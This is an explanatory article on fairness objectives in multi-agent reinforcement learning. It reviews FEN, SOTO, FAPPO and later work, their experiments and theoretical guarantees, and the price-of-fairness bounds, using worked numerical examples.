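*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) used a very similar objective to teach an agent varied skills without any reward from the environment. It trains a separate network to infer from the state which skill is active. FEN uses the controller's selection probabilities instead, which needs no extra network but measures something different. Suppose one sub-policy always walks to the top left corner. A separate network could identify the sub-policy with certainty when the agent is there, giving a reward of 0. But if the controller is equally likely to select any of the four sub-policies at that corner, FEN's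 reward is $\log \tfrac14$, about −1.4.

The reward for the diverse sub-policies does not include fairness. These sub-policies help by giving an agent something to do other than collect. In the trained agents, the controller was more likely to select the selfish sub-policy when the agent was below the mean, and one of the others when it was above.

### Estimating the mean by gossip

In a small team, the agents can simply report their utilities and calculate the mean. For larger teams, Jiang and Lu use a *gossip* algorithm, in which agents exchange estimates only with the neighbors they can observe. Each agent begins with its own utility as its estimate $\bar u_i$ of the mean, then repeatedly moves it towards its neighbors' estimates:

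$$\bar u_i \leftarrow \bar u_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\bar u_j - \bar u_i}{\max(d_i, d_j) + 1},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbors and $d_i$ is their number.

Suppose the agents with utilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) stand in a line and each communicates only with its neighbors. Every link then has a weight of 1/3. After one round, the estimates are about (0.33, 0.27, 0.17, 0.13), and after ten they are all between 0.21 and 0.24, close to the true mean of 0.225. The sum of the estimates never changes, because whatever one agent adds, its neighbor subtracts.

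Stopping early makes each agent's utility look fairer than it is, because the agent's estimate of the mean is still too close to its own utility. After one round, the richest agent would calculate a reward of 1.11 instead of 0.26. In the extreme case, an agent that monopolizes the resource and sees no other agents would use its own utility of 1 as the mean and calculate a reward of 10, the highest possible.

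Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2006) prove in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights* that with these weights, every estimate converges to the true mean even if the links keep changing, as long as the links that keep recurring together connect the whole team. Those links don't all have to be active at once. Agents don't need to know the size of the team, only how many neighbors each of their neighbors has. However, the proof assumes that every link works in both directions, and it doesn't give a general guarantee of how fast the estimates converge. Zimmer and colleagues note that the number of rounds generally has to exceed the length of the longest path information must travel, which can approach the number of agents.

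A NeurIPS reviewer of Jiang and Lu's paper objected to the term "fully decentralized" because other agents' utilities are usually private. The method meets the paper's definition, which allows messages between neighbors, but it works only if agents share their utilities truthfully.

### What the two propositions prove

Jiang and Lu give two theoretical results about a joint policy that maximizes every agent's long-run fair-efficient reward. The first is that such a policy is Pareto efficient. If the team left part of a resource unused, the agents could divide that part in proportion to their utilities. In the example, if the team could collect another 0.1, the utilities would rise from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.44, 0.22, 0.22, 0.11). Each agent's ratio to the mean would stay the same while the mean rose by 11%, so every agent's reward would also rise by 11%, and the original policy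 wasn't optimal. An optimal policy therefore uses the whole resource, so no agent can gain without another losing.

The second proposition is that when the team uses all its resources, the optimal policy divides them equally. If it didn't, agents above the mean could give up their excess and leave the others to divide what remains. Repeating this step leads to equal utilities and higher rewards for every agent.

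Both results follow more directly from an upper bound on the reward. No agent's reward can exceed the highest possible mean divided by $c\epsilon$, and every agent reaches this bound when a fully used resource is divided equally. If the team can achieve such a division, it maximizes every agent's reward at once.

The shorter argument also depends little on the exact formula. A reward of $\bar u - |u_i - \bar u|$ would pass the same test, as would many others that rise with the mean and fall with the agent's distance from it. One of Jiang and Lu's reviewers made this complaint, calling the choice of reward "fairly arbitrary". Another called the propositions "uninformative" and wanted a proof that the method minimizes the CV. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, Jiang and Lu's reply clarified the reviewers' concerns, and the reviewers agreed to accept the paper.

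The condition that an equal division must be achievable without waste is strong. Both proofs assume that agents can pass resources to each other in any proportion and without loss. This is nearly true of the resource square over a very long horizon, because the team can make handover losses negligible by taking longer turns. The assumption fails for policies A, B and C, where more equality means a smaller total.

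It also fails when only some agents can use a resource. Suppose four agents each have a utility of 0.2 and only agent 4 can collect another 0.1. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, collecting it would lower agent 4's reward from 2 to 0.52 and the others' rewards from 2 to 1.07, although nobody would lose any utility. The agents therefore get more reward by leaving the resource uncollected, which is not Pareto efficient. Zimmer and colleagues tested a similar situation in a collection game with ten agents, where only two could collect one of the three resources. With FEN, those two agents collected no more than the others.

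The reward also depends on the assumption that one agent hardly affects the mean utility. Jiang and Lu argue that self-interested agents easily bring the mean to its upper limit, where it stays whatever any one agent does. But agents that maximize the fair-efficient reward aren't self-interested in this sense, and in a team of four, each agent's utility has a weight of one quarter in the mean.

If several agents do badly at once, the mean drops and the reward can lead the others to do worse too. Suppose all four agents could have 0.2, but three of them have learned a poor policy that earns 0.1. The fourth gets a reward of only 0.18 because it is 60% above the mean. It could raise its reward to 1 by lowering its own utility to 0.1. Zimmer and colleagues think something like this caused FEN to fail in their traffic light simulation. Several agents probably chose a bad sub-policy at the same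 time, and the others followed to stay close to the mean, in a "vicious circle" that ended at the worst average. They report seeing the same pattern in several environments.

Once all four agents are at 0.1, none has an incentive to raise its utility alone, because moving to 0.2 would cut its reward from 1 to 0.18. The propositions don't rule this out. Their proofs compare one joint policy with another in which several agents change their behavior together, and don't address whether a single agent would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

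When agents share a resource equally and use it fully, a simple calculation suggests that those trained on the fair-efficient reward would not deviate, because taking an extra turn would move an agent away from the mean without raising the mean. This holds only for agents that pursue this reward instead of their own return.

### Sharing one resource

Jiang and Lu tested FEN in three small simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. The first, which they call job scheduling, is the task with the shared resource square. The resource is in a random place in each episode, and each agent can see only the three-by-three block of squares centered on its own.

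The comparison methods train agents on their own return, the team's average return, the lowest return, or the lowest return plus 0.01 times the average. "Inequity aversion" agents receive their own reward, reduced when others get more or less than they do. In the table below, "use" is the share of time that some agent occupies the resource, and the last two columns give the lowest and highest utilities among the agents.

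| Method | Use | CV | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 96% | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Average return | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Lowest return | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Lowest plus average | 63% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| FEN without hierarchy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A complete monopoly would have a CV of 2 by the paper's formula, so the selfish agents were fairly close to a monopoly. FEN reduced the CV by almost 90%, while resource use fell by only six percentage points. A single policy trained on the fair-efficient reward shared the resource nearly as equally but left it idle 43% of the time.

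The table shows more about how easily agents learn from each reward than about which objective is best. Using the resource all the time maximizes the average return, yet agents trained on that average used it only 84% of the time. A central controller trained on the average used it 61% of the time, and one trained on the lowest return used it 12% of the time. Jiang and Lu blame the large number of joint observations and actions. They used the same basic training settings for every method, which may have suited some better than others.

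The hierarchy accounts for a good part of FEN's advantage. Adding it to agents trained on the lowest return raised use from 47% to 62% and barely changed the CV. Adding it to agents trained on the lowest return plus the average raised use from 63% to 71% and lowered the CV from 0.39 to 0.28. FEN still did better on both measures, so its reward seems to help too.

### When early success makes later success easier

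The second task is named after the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten agents of different sizes and speeds try to reach three stationary items, and a new item appears in a random place whenever an agent collects one. Each item gives the agent a reward of 1 and makes it larger and faster, up to a limit, so an agent that starts with an advantage can increase it. Episodes last 1,000 steps.

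Together, FEN agents collected 830 items on average, compared with 791 for selfish agents. The coefficient of variation (CV) was 0.06 for FEN agents and 0.86 for selfish agents. The least successful FEN agent collected 79 items and the most successful 94, compared with 1 and 202 among selfish agents.

The total is probably higher because of the limit on growth. With the paper's settings, even the smallest and slowest agent reaches full size and speed after about 28 items. Any further items are worth more to the team if they go to agents that are still growing, and under FEN, every agent collected enough to reach the limit. Equality in this game is therefore partly a way to raise the team's total. The difference of 39 items is uncertain, because the selfish agents' total had a standard deviation of 62, but the difference in CV is too large to be due to chance.

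Without the hierarchy, agents trained on the fair-efficient reward divided the items just as equally but collected only 251, and training took about 6,000 episodes instead of 300. The diverse sub-policies mattered less. When the experimenters replaced them with random actions after training, the team collected 834 items and the CV rose only to 0.08, though the lowest count fell from 79 to 66. Agents following the learned sub-policies stayed away from the items and gathered in different corners of the field. Random movement evidently has much the same effect, since an agent that moves at random also leaves most items to others.

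Gossip made little difference in this task. With it, the team collected 841 items with a CV of 0.07. Jiang and Lu report results with gossip for only this one of the three tasks, and all ten agents shared neural network weights, so each agent's experience helped train the others. The agents also shared weights in the resource task and had separate networks only in the third task, so none of the original experiments tested gossip and separate learning together.

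### Making parts for a common product

In the third task, five agents collect gems of three types in an 8×8 grid. Each agent needs a different combination of gems to make its part and gets a reward of 1 for every part, plus 0.01 for every gem. A product consists of one part from each agent and takes 12 gems in total. The episode ends after the team has collected 700 gems, so the team can make at most 58 products.

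FEN agents made 48 products, while selfish agents made 19. Agents trained with the best comparison method, which maximizes the lowest return plus the average, made 23, and FEN agents without the hierarchy made 15. FEN also had the lowest CV, 0.10 against 0.38 for selfish agents.

This is a large improvement, but the task can't show how much production a team would give up for equality. The number of products depends on the agent that makes the fewest parts, so one agent's surplus parts are wasted and the team needs fairly equal output to be productive. The result does show that agents with different needs can learn to leave one another the right gems, which was probably the harder part.

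Later tests have been less favorable to FEN. In the navigation task of *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it had very low success rates. *DECAF* (2025), a paper on resource allocation, gave FEN agents direct information about the others' utilities, on the expectation that this version would be stronger than the one with gossip. Zimmer and colleagues found such a difference when they repeated the shared-resource task with separate networks for all agents. The CV rose from 0.37 when agents knew the mean to 0.84 when they estimated it by gossip, and resource use fell from 93% to 72%.

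## Optimizing a chosen welfare function from local information

FEN's reward is fixed apart from one constant, so a designer who prefers policy B to the equal returns of policy C can do little to train for it. The *Self-Oriented Team-Oriented network* (SOTO) of Zimmer and colleagues lets the designer choose the welfare function. The agents follow the welfare gradient, which multiplies each agent's advantage by that agent's weight, but they estimate it from their own observations and from messages instead of with a central critic.

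### Two policies in each agent

Every agent has a critic that sees only the agent's local observation and predicts its own return. After a step in which the observation changes from $o_i$ to $o_i'$, the agent estimates its advantage as

$$\hat A_i = r_i + \gamma \hat V_i(o_i') - \hat V_i(o_i).$$

The agents send each other these estimates, and each one updates its policy with the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j \hat A_j$.

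Suppose agent 1 leaves the shared resource square while agent 2 stands next to it. Agent 2's critic estimates a value of 2 for its view before the move and 5 for its view afterward, with the square free. At $\gamma = 0.98$, agent 2's advantage is $0.98 \times 5 - 2 = 2.9$. Agent 1 loses its place, so its advantage is, say, −3. Proportional fairness divides each advantage by that agent's return. If agent 1 has a return of 10 and agent 2 has a return of 2, the weighted sum is $-3/10 + 2.9/2 = +1.15$, and agent 1 becomes more likely to leave. The unweighted sum is −0.1, which would make agent 1 less likely to leave.

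Agent 2's advantage of 2.9 also reflects agent 2's own actions and chance, but agent 1 gets the credit or blame for all of it. An agent that has just learned to collect resources well may therefore unlearn it because the others did badly for a while.

SOTO protects this skill by keeping it in a separate network. The *self-oriented policy* learns only from the agent's own advantages, to maximize the agent's own return. The *team-oriented policy* learns from the weighted sum and takes as input the agent's observation, the self-oriented policy's action probabilities, and the returns of the agent's neighbors. An agent with a lower return than its neighbors can copy the self-oriented policy, while one with a higher return can learn to act differently.

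During training, each agent chooses at random which of its two policies to follow. In episode $e$ of $E$, the probability of following the self-oriented one is

$$\beta = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{e}{0.5E}\Big).$$

With 1,000 episodes, $\beta$ falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at episode 250 and 0 at episode 500. After every batch of steps, the agent trains only the policy it has just followed, then randomly draws which policy to follow next. Each policy therefore learns only from data it generated. In the second half of training, the self-oriented network no longer changes, and the team-oriented policy makes all the decisions.

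### The numbers agents exchange

At every step, including after training, each agent sends its neighbors its current estimate of its return. The estimate starts at zero in each episode and grows as rewards arrive, so the policy can respond to who is ahead in that episode. During training, agents also exchange their estimated advantages. They never send observations or actions. The method relies on agents reporting truthfully.

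With centralized training, the advantages go to the whole team. In the fully decentralized version, they go only to neighbors, and each agent sets the advantages it doesn't receive to zero. This can reverse an update. In policy A, with returns of (12, 6, 1), an action with advantages of (+2, −0.5, −0.5) has a weighted advantage of −0.417 under proportional fairness. If agent 3, which has the largest weight because its return is lowest, is out of agent 1's range, agent 1 calculates $2/12 - 0.5/6 = +0.083$ and makes the action more likely. Generalized Gini welfare has a further difficulty because its weights depend on ranks in the whole team, and an agent that hears only from its neighbors can't be sure of anyone's rank.

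The exchange requires little communication. Zimmer and colleagues count each number sent to one recipient as a message. Under SOTO, an agent with one user and $k$ neighbors in a team of $N$ sends $2k$ messages per step when fully decentralized, and $k + (1 + 1/M)(N-1)$ with centralized training and batches of $M$ steps. With ten agents, three neighbors and batches of 50, that is 6 and about 12 messages, respectively. FEN's gossip takes 30 with the ten rounds and three recipients per round used in the experiments.

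### The criticism of FEN

Zimmer and colleagues object to FEN mainly because it implicitly assumes that agents have equal access to resources and because it defines fairness through the coefficient of variation (CV), which doesn't guarantee efficiency.

The collection game with a restricted resource supports the first objection. FEN's two privileged agents collected no more than the others, while SOTO agents trained with alpha-fairness collected a lot of the restricted resource. SOTO with Gini welfare did better than FEN on both efficiency and equity.

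The second objection is a little unfair to Jiang and Lu, whose reward also rises with the team's mean. It applies more clearly to using the CV to compare methods. Zimmer and colleagues suspect that FEN sometimes scores well on the CV because its agents collect little, and their traffic results are consistent with this.

### Tests in three environments

Every method used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for training, and the results are averages over the last 50 episodes of five runs. Agents didn't share network weights except in the COMA and WQMIX comparisons. Selfish agents performed nearly twice as well as in Jiang and Lu's experiments because of better training settings, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

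SOTO used either alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 0.9$ or Gini weights that halve with each rank from the lowest return to the highest. These settings differ greatly in how strongly they favor worse-off agents. With ten agents, the Gini weight of the agent with the lowest return is 512 times that of the agent with the highest. Under alpha-fairness, an agent with a tenth of another's return has only about eight times the other's weight. Differences between the two versions of SOTO may therefore be due more to these settings than to the families of welfare functions.

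In the ordinary Matthew effect game, the main baseline for SOTO was "Basic", which follows the same welfare gradient and receives the neighbors' returns but has no self-oriented policy. SOTO improved on Basic in every respect, for both welfare functions and with both centralized and fully decentralized training. With Gini welfare, it also beat FEN on both total income and equality. With alpha-fairness, the poorest agent did better than under FEN, but the CV was not lower.

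The traffic simulation had nine crossings in a 3×3 grid. One agent at each crossing chose among four traffic light phases, 500 times per episode, and its reward fell as cars waited longer there. Some crossings had more traffic than others. Both versions of SOTO, centralized and fully decentralized, had the lowest waiting times. Selfish agents did worse than a well-tuned fixed timetable, and FEN had the longest total waiting time, despite a lower CV than random switching.

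Bad decisions in this simulation can block the whole grid, which then stays blocked for the rest of the episode whatever the agents do. A method that sometimes causes gridlock early may therefore look far worse than one that avoids it, even if the two perform similarly in normal traffic.

In another experiment, two roads at each crossing counted as separate users, which made 18 users for nine agents. SOTO still worked, but the outcome was no fairer than with one user per crossing.

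In the third simulation, 16 computers shared a network with 20 switches, and each computer's agent set its allowed bandwidth. The reward was

$$r_i = a_i\,(1 - 2q_{\max}),$$

where $a_i$ is the bandwidth and $q_{\max}$ is the length of the longest queue anywhere in the network. An agent with a bandwidth of 10 gets a reward of 5 when $q_{\max}$ is 0.25, but −5 when it is 0.75. One greedy computer can therefore turn everyone's reward negative. SOTO combined a high total bandwidth with a lower CV than FEN. Giving every computer the same fixed bandwidth led to the lowest CV, as one would expect, but the total was lower than with the learning methods other than FEN.

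The traffic and network tasks could use only Gini welfare, because their rewards can be negative. SOTO's training method works with any welfare function, as claimed, but a task's rewards can still limit the choice.

### What the separate policy contributes

Further experiments in the Matthew effect game examined why SOTO did better than Basic. One possible explanation was that SOTO's team-oriented policy has more inputs. To test this, the experimenters replaced the trained self-oriented policy with a random, untrained one, which kept the number of inputs the same. Performance was clearly worse, so the content of the self-oriented policy's suggestions matters.

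Zimmer and colleagues also tested whether the training schedule alone made the difference. They trained Basic's single network first on the agent's own return and then gradually on welfare. It kept up with SOTO at first but got worse as the welfare signal took over. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Training the self-oriented policy completely before starting on the team-oriented one needed more data than shifting gradually from one to the other.

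FEN's hierarchy was not a good substitute for SOTO's pair of policies. When its controller learned from Gini welfare instead of the fair-efficient reward, the agents collected plenty of resources but shared them less equally than agents trained with SOTO or the original FEN. Giving FEN the neighbors' returns as extra inputs didn't help.

These comparisons are good evidence for the two networks, but nearly all come from one game. In that game, an agent must become good at collecting before it has much to share, which suits a method that teaches agents to be selfish first.

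### Where simpler methods do as well or better

On the shared resource square, the self-oriented policy brings little or no benefit. The table shows resource use and CV with centralized training, where FEN agents know the team's mean utility, and with fully decentralized training, where they estimate it by gossip.

| Method | Use, centralized | CV, centralized | Use, decentralized | CV, decentralized |
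|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 100% | 1.64 | 100% | 1.64 |
| FEN | 93% | 0.37 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Basic, Gini welfare | 91% | 0.10 | 79% | 1.12 |
| SOTO, Gini welfare | 91% | 0.12 | 87% | 1.07 |
| Basic, alpha-fairness | 90% | 0.24 | 71% | 1.36 |
| SOTO, alpha-fairness | 94% | 0.23 | 94% | 1.61 |

With centralized training, Basic and SOTO were practically equal, and both shared the resource more evenly than FEN. Two methods with a central critic, which Zimmer and colleagues adapted to Gini welfare, had the lowest CVs in this task. Their critics take every agent's observations and actions as input, so they can estimate an agent's effect on the others with less bias. The same methods did poorly in the Matthew effect game, which has ten agents. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of scaling up a central critic.

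The fully decentralized results are much worse. SOTO with alpha-fairness has almost the same CV as agents that learn selfishly, and on average its best-off agent uses the resource 89% of the time while the worst-off gets nothing. Agents count as neighbors in this task only if they are at most one square apart. An agent on the resource square often has none or only some of the other three agents as neighbors, and the advantages of non-neighbors are set to zero. An agent with no neighbors learns only from its own advantage, as a selfish agent does.

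FEN has the lowest CV in this setting, but its gossip messages were allowed to reach agents anywhere on the grid, while SOTO's went only to neighbors. The comparison therefore can't show whether FEN's reward is better suited to fully decentralized learning or whether its agents had better information. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of around 0.4 for both FEN and SOTO with Gini welfare.

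Even with centralized training, the standard deviation of the CV was 0.42 for FEN and 0.19 for SOTO with Gini welfare, in both cases larger than the average CV. With only five runs per method, small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Zimmer and colleagues also give a theorem about how close the welfare gradient gets to the best possible welfare, $W^*$, when agents rely on local estimates. With batches of unlimited size, the gap after $k$ updates satisfies

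$$W^* - W_k \;\le\; \max\Big(\rho,\; \frac{g}{1 + \kappa g k}\Big),$$

where $g$ is the gap at the start and $\kappa$ depends on such things as the size of the steps. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ until it reaches a distance $\rho$, and the theorem promises nothing better than that. The distance is proportional to

$$L B\, E_{\text{return}} + M\, E_{\text{advantage}} + M\, E_{\text{others}}.$$

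$M$ is the steepest slope of the welfare function, $L$ limits how fast the slope can change, and $B$ is the largest estimated advantage. The three error terms are:

- **$E_{\text{return}}$**, the error in the estimated returns, which determine the weights;
- **$E_{\text{advantage}}$**, the error in each agent's estimate of its own advantage;
- **$E_{\text{others}}$**, the size of the effects that an agent's actions have on the other agents' advantages, which the local critics ignore.

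Better critics can reduce the first two, but the third depends on the environment and matters most for fairness. In the proof, agent $j$'s advantage depends only on agent $j$'s own observation and action, so it averages to zero whatever agent $i$ does and contributes nothing to agent $i$'s expected update. This leaves only agent $i$'s own advantage multiplied by a positive weight, which is the direction a selfish agent would take. The practical algorithm can do better because it calculates agent $j$'s advantage from rewards and observations that agent $i$ may have influenced, as in the example of the vacated square. The theorem treats all of this influence as error.

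On the resource square, one agent can lose 500 in a handover while another gains 499. The neglected effect is about as large as anything the agents could learn, so $\rho$ is probably too wide to be informative. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the third error is not negligible when agents depend on each other. It would be small at a set of traffic lights far from any others, but agents that don't affect each other have little need for a fair objective, since each can maximize its own return without harming the others.

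In 2026, Xu and colleagues raised a different objection, that SOTO's guarantee relies on idealized assumptions such as a concave objective. Alpha-fairness and Gini welfare are concave in the returns, but training adjusts the policies' parameters, so the theorem also requires every return to be concave in those parameters. This fails even in simple cases. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, earns 1 if it chooses correctly, and does so with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, as many policies with two actions would. Its return is 0.018 at $\theta = -4$ and 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. If the return were concave, its value at the midpoint, $\theta = -2$, would be at least the average of these, 0.259, but it is 0.119.

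Decentralized learning can also get stuck at a poor local optimum because the agents have separate policies. If two agents must push a crate together and each pushes with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 0.25, less than 0.5, the average of the success rates for never pushing and always pushing. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) shows that learning can get stuck this way even when the agents share one reward and observe everything. Better networks wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from the agents acting independently.

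Zimmer and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. Their appendix extends the theorem to objectives that are concave only in some region around the initial parameters, which they say covers neural networks. The guarantee then concerns a local optimum in that region. But nothing ensures that a network starts in such a region, and an agent with the one-parameter policy above doesn't if it starts at $\theta = -2$. Xu and colleagues' guarantee avoids the concavity assumption but requires each agent to observe the full state, so it isn't a replacement for decentralized learning. They also didn't test their algorithms against SOTO.

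To argue that each update raises welfare, the printed proof also wrongly treats the tangent to the welfare function as a lower bound on the function. The tangent to a concave function is an upper bound. For example, when a return rises from 1 to 2, the tangent to the logarithm at 1 rises by 1, but the logarithm rises by only 0.69. For alpha-fairness, smaller steps would repair the argument as long as returns stay well above zero, because the slope then changes gradually. This repair doesn't work for the Gini welfare function, which SOTO used in most of its tests, because Gini weights jump when two agents change ranks.

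Because batches are always finite, the guarantee also weakens with each update. After $k$ updates, it holds with probability $(1-\iota)^k$, where $\iota$ is the chance of a bad gradient estimate in one update. With $\iota = 0.001$, this probability falls to about 37% after 1,000 updates.

### Fairness-aware PPO

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop SOTO's second policy. They had presented the method in a 2024 workshop paper, *Towards Fair and Equitable Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In *Fairness-Aware multi-agent PPO* (FAPPO), each agent has one policy and a local critic, and learns by PPO with Gini weights. A second version, AT-FAPPO, lets agents share information during training through self-attention, which learns how much weight each agent should give to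 what the others send.

The experiments compared both versions with SOTO, FEN and several general methods. FAPPO and AT-FAPPO had the highest total reward and the lowest CV in a small grid world with three agents and random transitions. They also did best in the Matthew effect game on total income, CV and the poorest agent's income. The paper presents these results only as charts. *Fair Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a project page by one of the paper's authors, gives a few numbers, such as a CV of 0.21 for FAPPO against 0.45 for QMIX, a general method for teams, but none for SOTO.

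It is hard to see from the equations why FAPPO should produce fair outcomes. An agent's update uses only its own advantage, multiplied by its Gini weight, and a positive weight changes how fast the agent learns but not its goal. In policy A, if an action had advantages of (+2, −0.5, −0.5), agent 1 would value it at $\tfrac18 \times 2 = +0.25$ and become more likely to take it, because its calculation leaves out the losses of agents 2 and 3. The weighted sum of all three advantages is −0.125.

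Siddique and colleagues also say they use the team's reward to approximate each agent's own. That would make each agent take the others into account. But if the team reward is a single number, all agents have the same return, so the Gini weights have no differences to act on and maximizing the objective amounts to maximizing the total. The three-page paper doesn't resolve this.

The choice of test may explain part of the result. Independent PPO agents with no fairness objective also did well in the random grid world. If agents hardly affect each other there, selfish learning is already close to optimal for every welfare function, and SOTO's additional network only makes training harder. Siddique and colleagues suggest that SOTO and FEN did badly because they are designed for environments where agents need information about their neighbors. FAPPO's gain over SOTO is therefore promising evidence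 for a simpler architecture, but it doesn't show that agents can do without the others' advantages when their interests conflict.

### Traffic control and work from 2026

Traffic lights have become the main application of Gini welfare in decentralized learning. *Fairness in Traffic Control* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) adapts three existing multi-agent methods so that each agent keeps a local value function while contributing to Gini welfare. It tests them in six traffic environments with different layouts, compared with SOTO's single grid, and reports consistent gains over existing methods in both efficiency and equity. A journal version, *Fair Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Control* (2025), adds that standard methods often treat crossings unequally. The approach does not need SOTO's architecture, but beating methods that maximize expected reward is an easier test than beating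 SOTO.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (February 2026), each agent likewise has a single policy and its own critic, shares no network weights and sees only a square window of the world. The agents pursue proportional fairness, which makes the method similar to Zimmer and colleagues' Basic. Each agent still needs the others' advantages while it learns, so the method is not fully decentralized.

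*Learning to Contest* (2026) replaces reports with observation. Each agent uses attention to compare the observed behavior of all the others and infer which are competing for a resource. The result doesn't depend on the order or number of agents, so one trained policy can also run in teams of sizes not seen in training, whereas SOTO's networks take a fixed set of inputs. The paper still takes its upper limit on fairness from a central allocator that gives each resource to the agent most in need. It finds that agents can influence each other efficiently by reciprocating when several can compete for part of a resource, but not when only one can use it at a time.

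## How much total return equality costs

A fair objective can steer a team away from the joint policy with the largest total, and a designer will want to know how much that costs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a measure for this. The *price of fairness* is the share of the greatest possible total that a group loses by choosing the fair optimum:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\text{fair}}}{T_{\max}}.$$

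In the running example, policy A has the largest total return, 19. Proportional fairness selects B, whose total of 16 is lower than A's by 3/19, or about 16%. Max-min welfare selects C, whose total of 13.5 is about 29% lower than A's.

The loss in total return depends on which policies are available. If the team may follow A in some episodes and B in the others, proportional fairness selects A about 14.5% of the time, which raises the expected total to 16.4 and reduces the loss to 13.5%. Max-min welfare still selects C, because none of the three policies gives agent 3 more than 4.5.

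The drop in total return also doesn't show how much each agent loses. Moving from A to B reduces the team's total return by 16%, but it reduces agent 1's return by 42%. Individual losses like this can block a change that would help the group. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of air traffic, where researchers proposed schedules that could dramatically cut the cost of delays. Most of the proposals were never put into practice, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out.

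### Worst-case bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price can get for a broad family of problems. They assume that no return is negative and that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. For the simplest form of their bounds, every agent must also have the same maximum return, meaning the most it could get if the team worked only for that agent. With $N$ agents, the price is then at most

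$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{N}-1}{N} \;\text{ for proportional fairness,} \qquad 1 - \frac{4N}{(N+1)^2} \;\text{ for max-min fairness.}$$

For two agents, this comes to about 9% and 11%. For ten agents, it is about 47% and 67%.

A lottery over policies shows where the max-min bound comes from. Let each agent's maximum return be 1, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s return under the policy with the largest total, $S$. Before each episode, the team draws a policy at random. It follows the policy with the largest total with probability $t$, and the policy that is best for agent $i$ with probability $t(1-u_i)$. Agent $i$ can then expect at least

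$$t\,u_i + t(1-u_i) = t.$$

The probabilities add up to 1 if $t = 1/(N+1-S)$. Max-min fairness therefore gives every agent at least $t$, so the fair total is at least $N/(N+1-S)$. As a share of $S$, this lower limit is smallest when $S = (N+1)/2$, which gives the bound.

Mo and Walrand's network with two links is exactly this worst case for three agents. One connection crosses both links, and each unit it gets takes one unit from each of the other two connections. The largest possible total is 12, and equal rates add up to 9, so equality reduces the total by 25%. Proportional fairness gives rates of (2, 4, 4) and reduces the total by about 17%, just below its bound of 18%.

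In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), the same three researchers extended the analysis to the whole alpha-fairness family. Under the same assumptions, the price is at most

$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le N} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + N - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (N-x)\,x}.$$

In a larger version of the network, $x$ short connections each use their own link and the other $N-x$ connections cross all $x$ links. The fraction is the share of the largest possible total that remains when this network divides its capacity by alpha-fairness. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to the bound for proportional fairness, and for very large $\alpha$ it approaches the max-min bound.

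| Agents | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 34% | 47% | 56% | 67% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 90% | 96% |

These bounds are upper limits that allow for cases where one agent in a large team gets in the way of many others. The actual loss in total return is often far lower. For instance, turn-taking on the shared resource square lowers total return by 4% with four agents.

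The max-min bound of 25% for three agents assumes that their maximum returns are equal. Policy C exceeds this bound, reducing the total return by 29%, because the agents' maximum returns in the example are 12, 6 and 4.5. When maximum returns differ, max-min fairness can lose almost the entire total. Proportional fairness keeps at least $1/N$ of the largest total as long as the team may mix policies, because Kelly's condition implies that no agent could get more than $N$ times its proportionally fair return under any other policy.

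### What makes equality expensive

The loss from switching is the easiest to calculate. If agents take turns of $k$ steps on the resource square and each handover wastes one step, they lose $1/k$ of the total return, which is 20% for turns of 5 steps, 4% for 25 and 0.4% for 250. Longer turns reduce this loss, but agents wait longer for their turn.

Fairness can reduce total return far more when agents differ in productivity. Suppose two users share a radio channel, and the slower user's data rate is a fraction $r$ of the faster user's. Proportional fairness gives each user half the time, which reduces total return by a fraction $(1-r)/2$ of its maximum. Max-min fairness gives both users the same return, which reduces the total by $(1-r)/(1+r)$. With rates of 10 and 9, both reductions are about 5%. With rates of 10 and 1, the reduction is 45% under proportional fairness and 82% under max-min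 fairness.

These calculations assume that an agent's return is proportional to its share. With diminishing returns, equality reduces the total return by less. If the two users' returns are 10 and 9 times the square root of their shares of the time, equal shares give a total only 0.14% below the maximum. If the users were equally productive, equal shares would maximize the total.

Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent with a share $x$ of a machine's time earns $x^2$, because long jobs are more productive. One agent with the whole machine earns 1, while two agents with half each earn 1/4 each, so equal shares reduce the total return by 50%. If the agents instead use the whole machine in alternate episodes, each earns 1/2 on average, and equality doesn't reduce the total. Max-min welfare of expected returns is higher with alternation, while expected max-min welfare is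 higher with equal shares in every episode, despite the 50% loss.

Fairness reduces total return least when agents are similar, can hand over quickly and gain less from each additional unit. The Matthew effect game has some increasing and some diminishing returns, since agents get faster as they collect items but stop improving at a limit.

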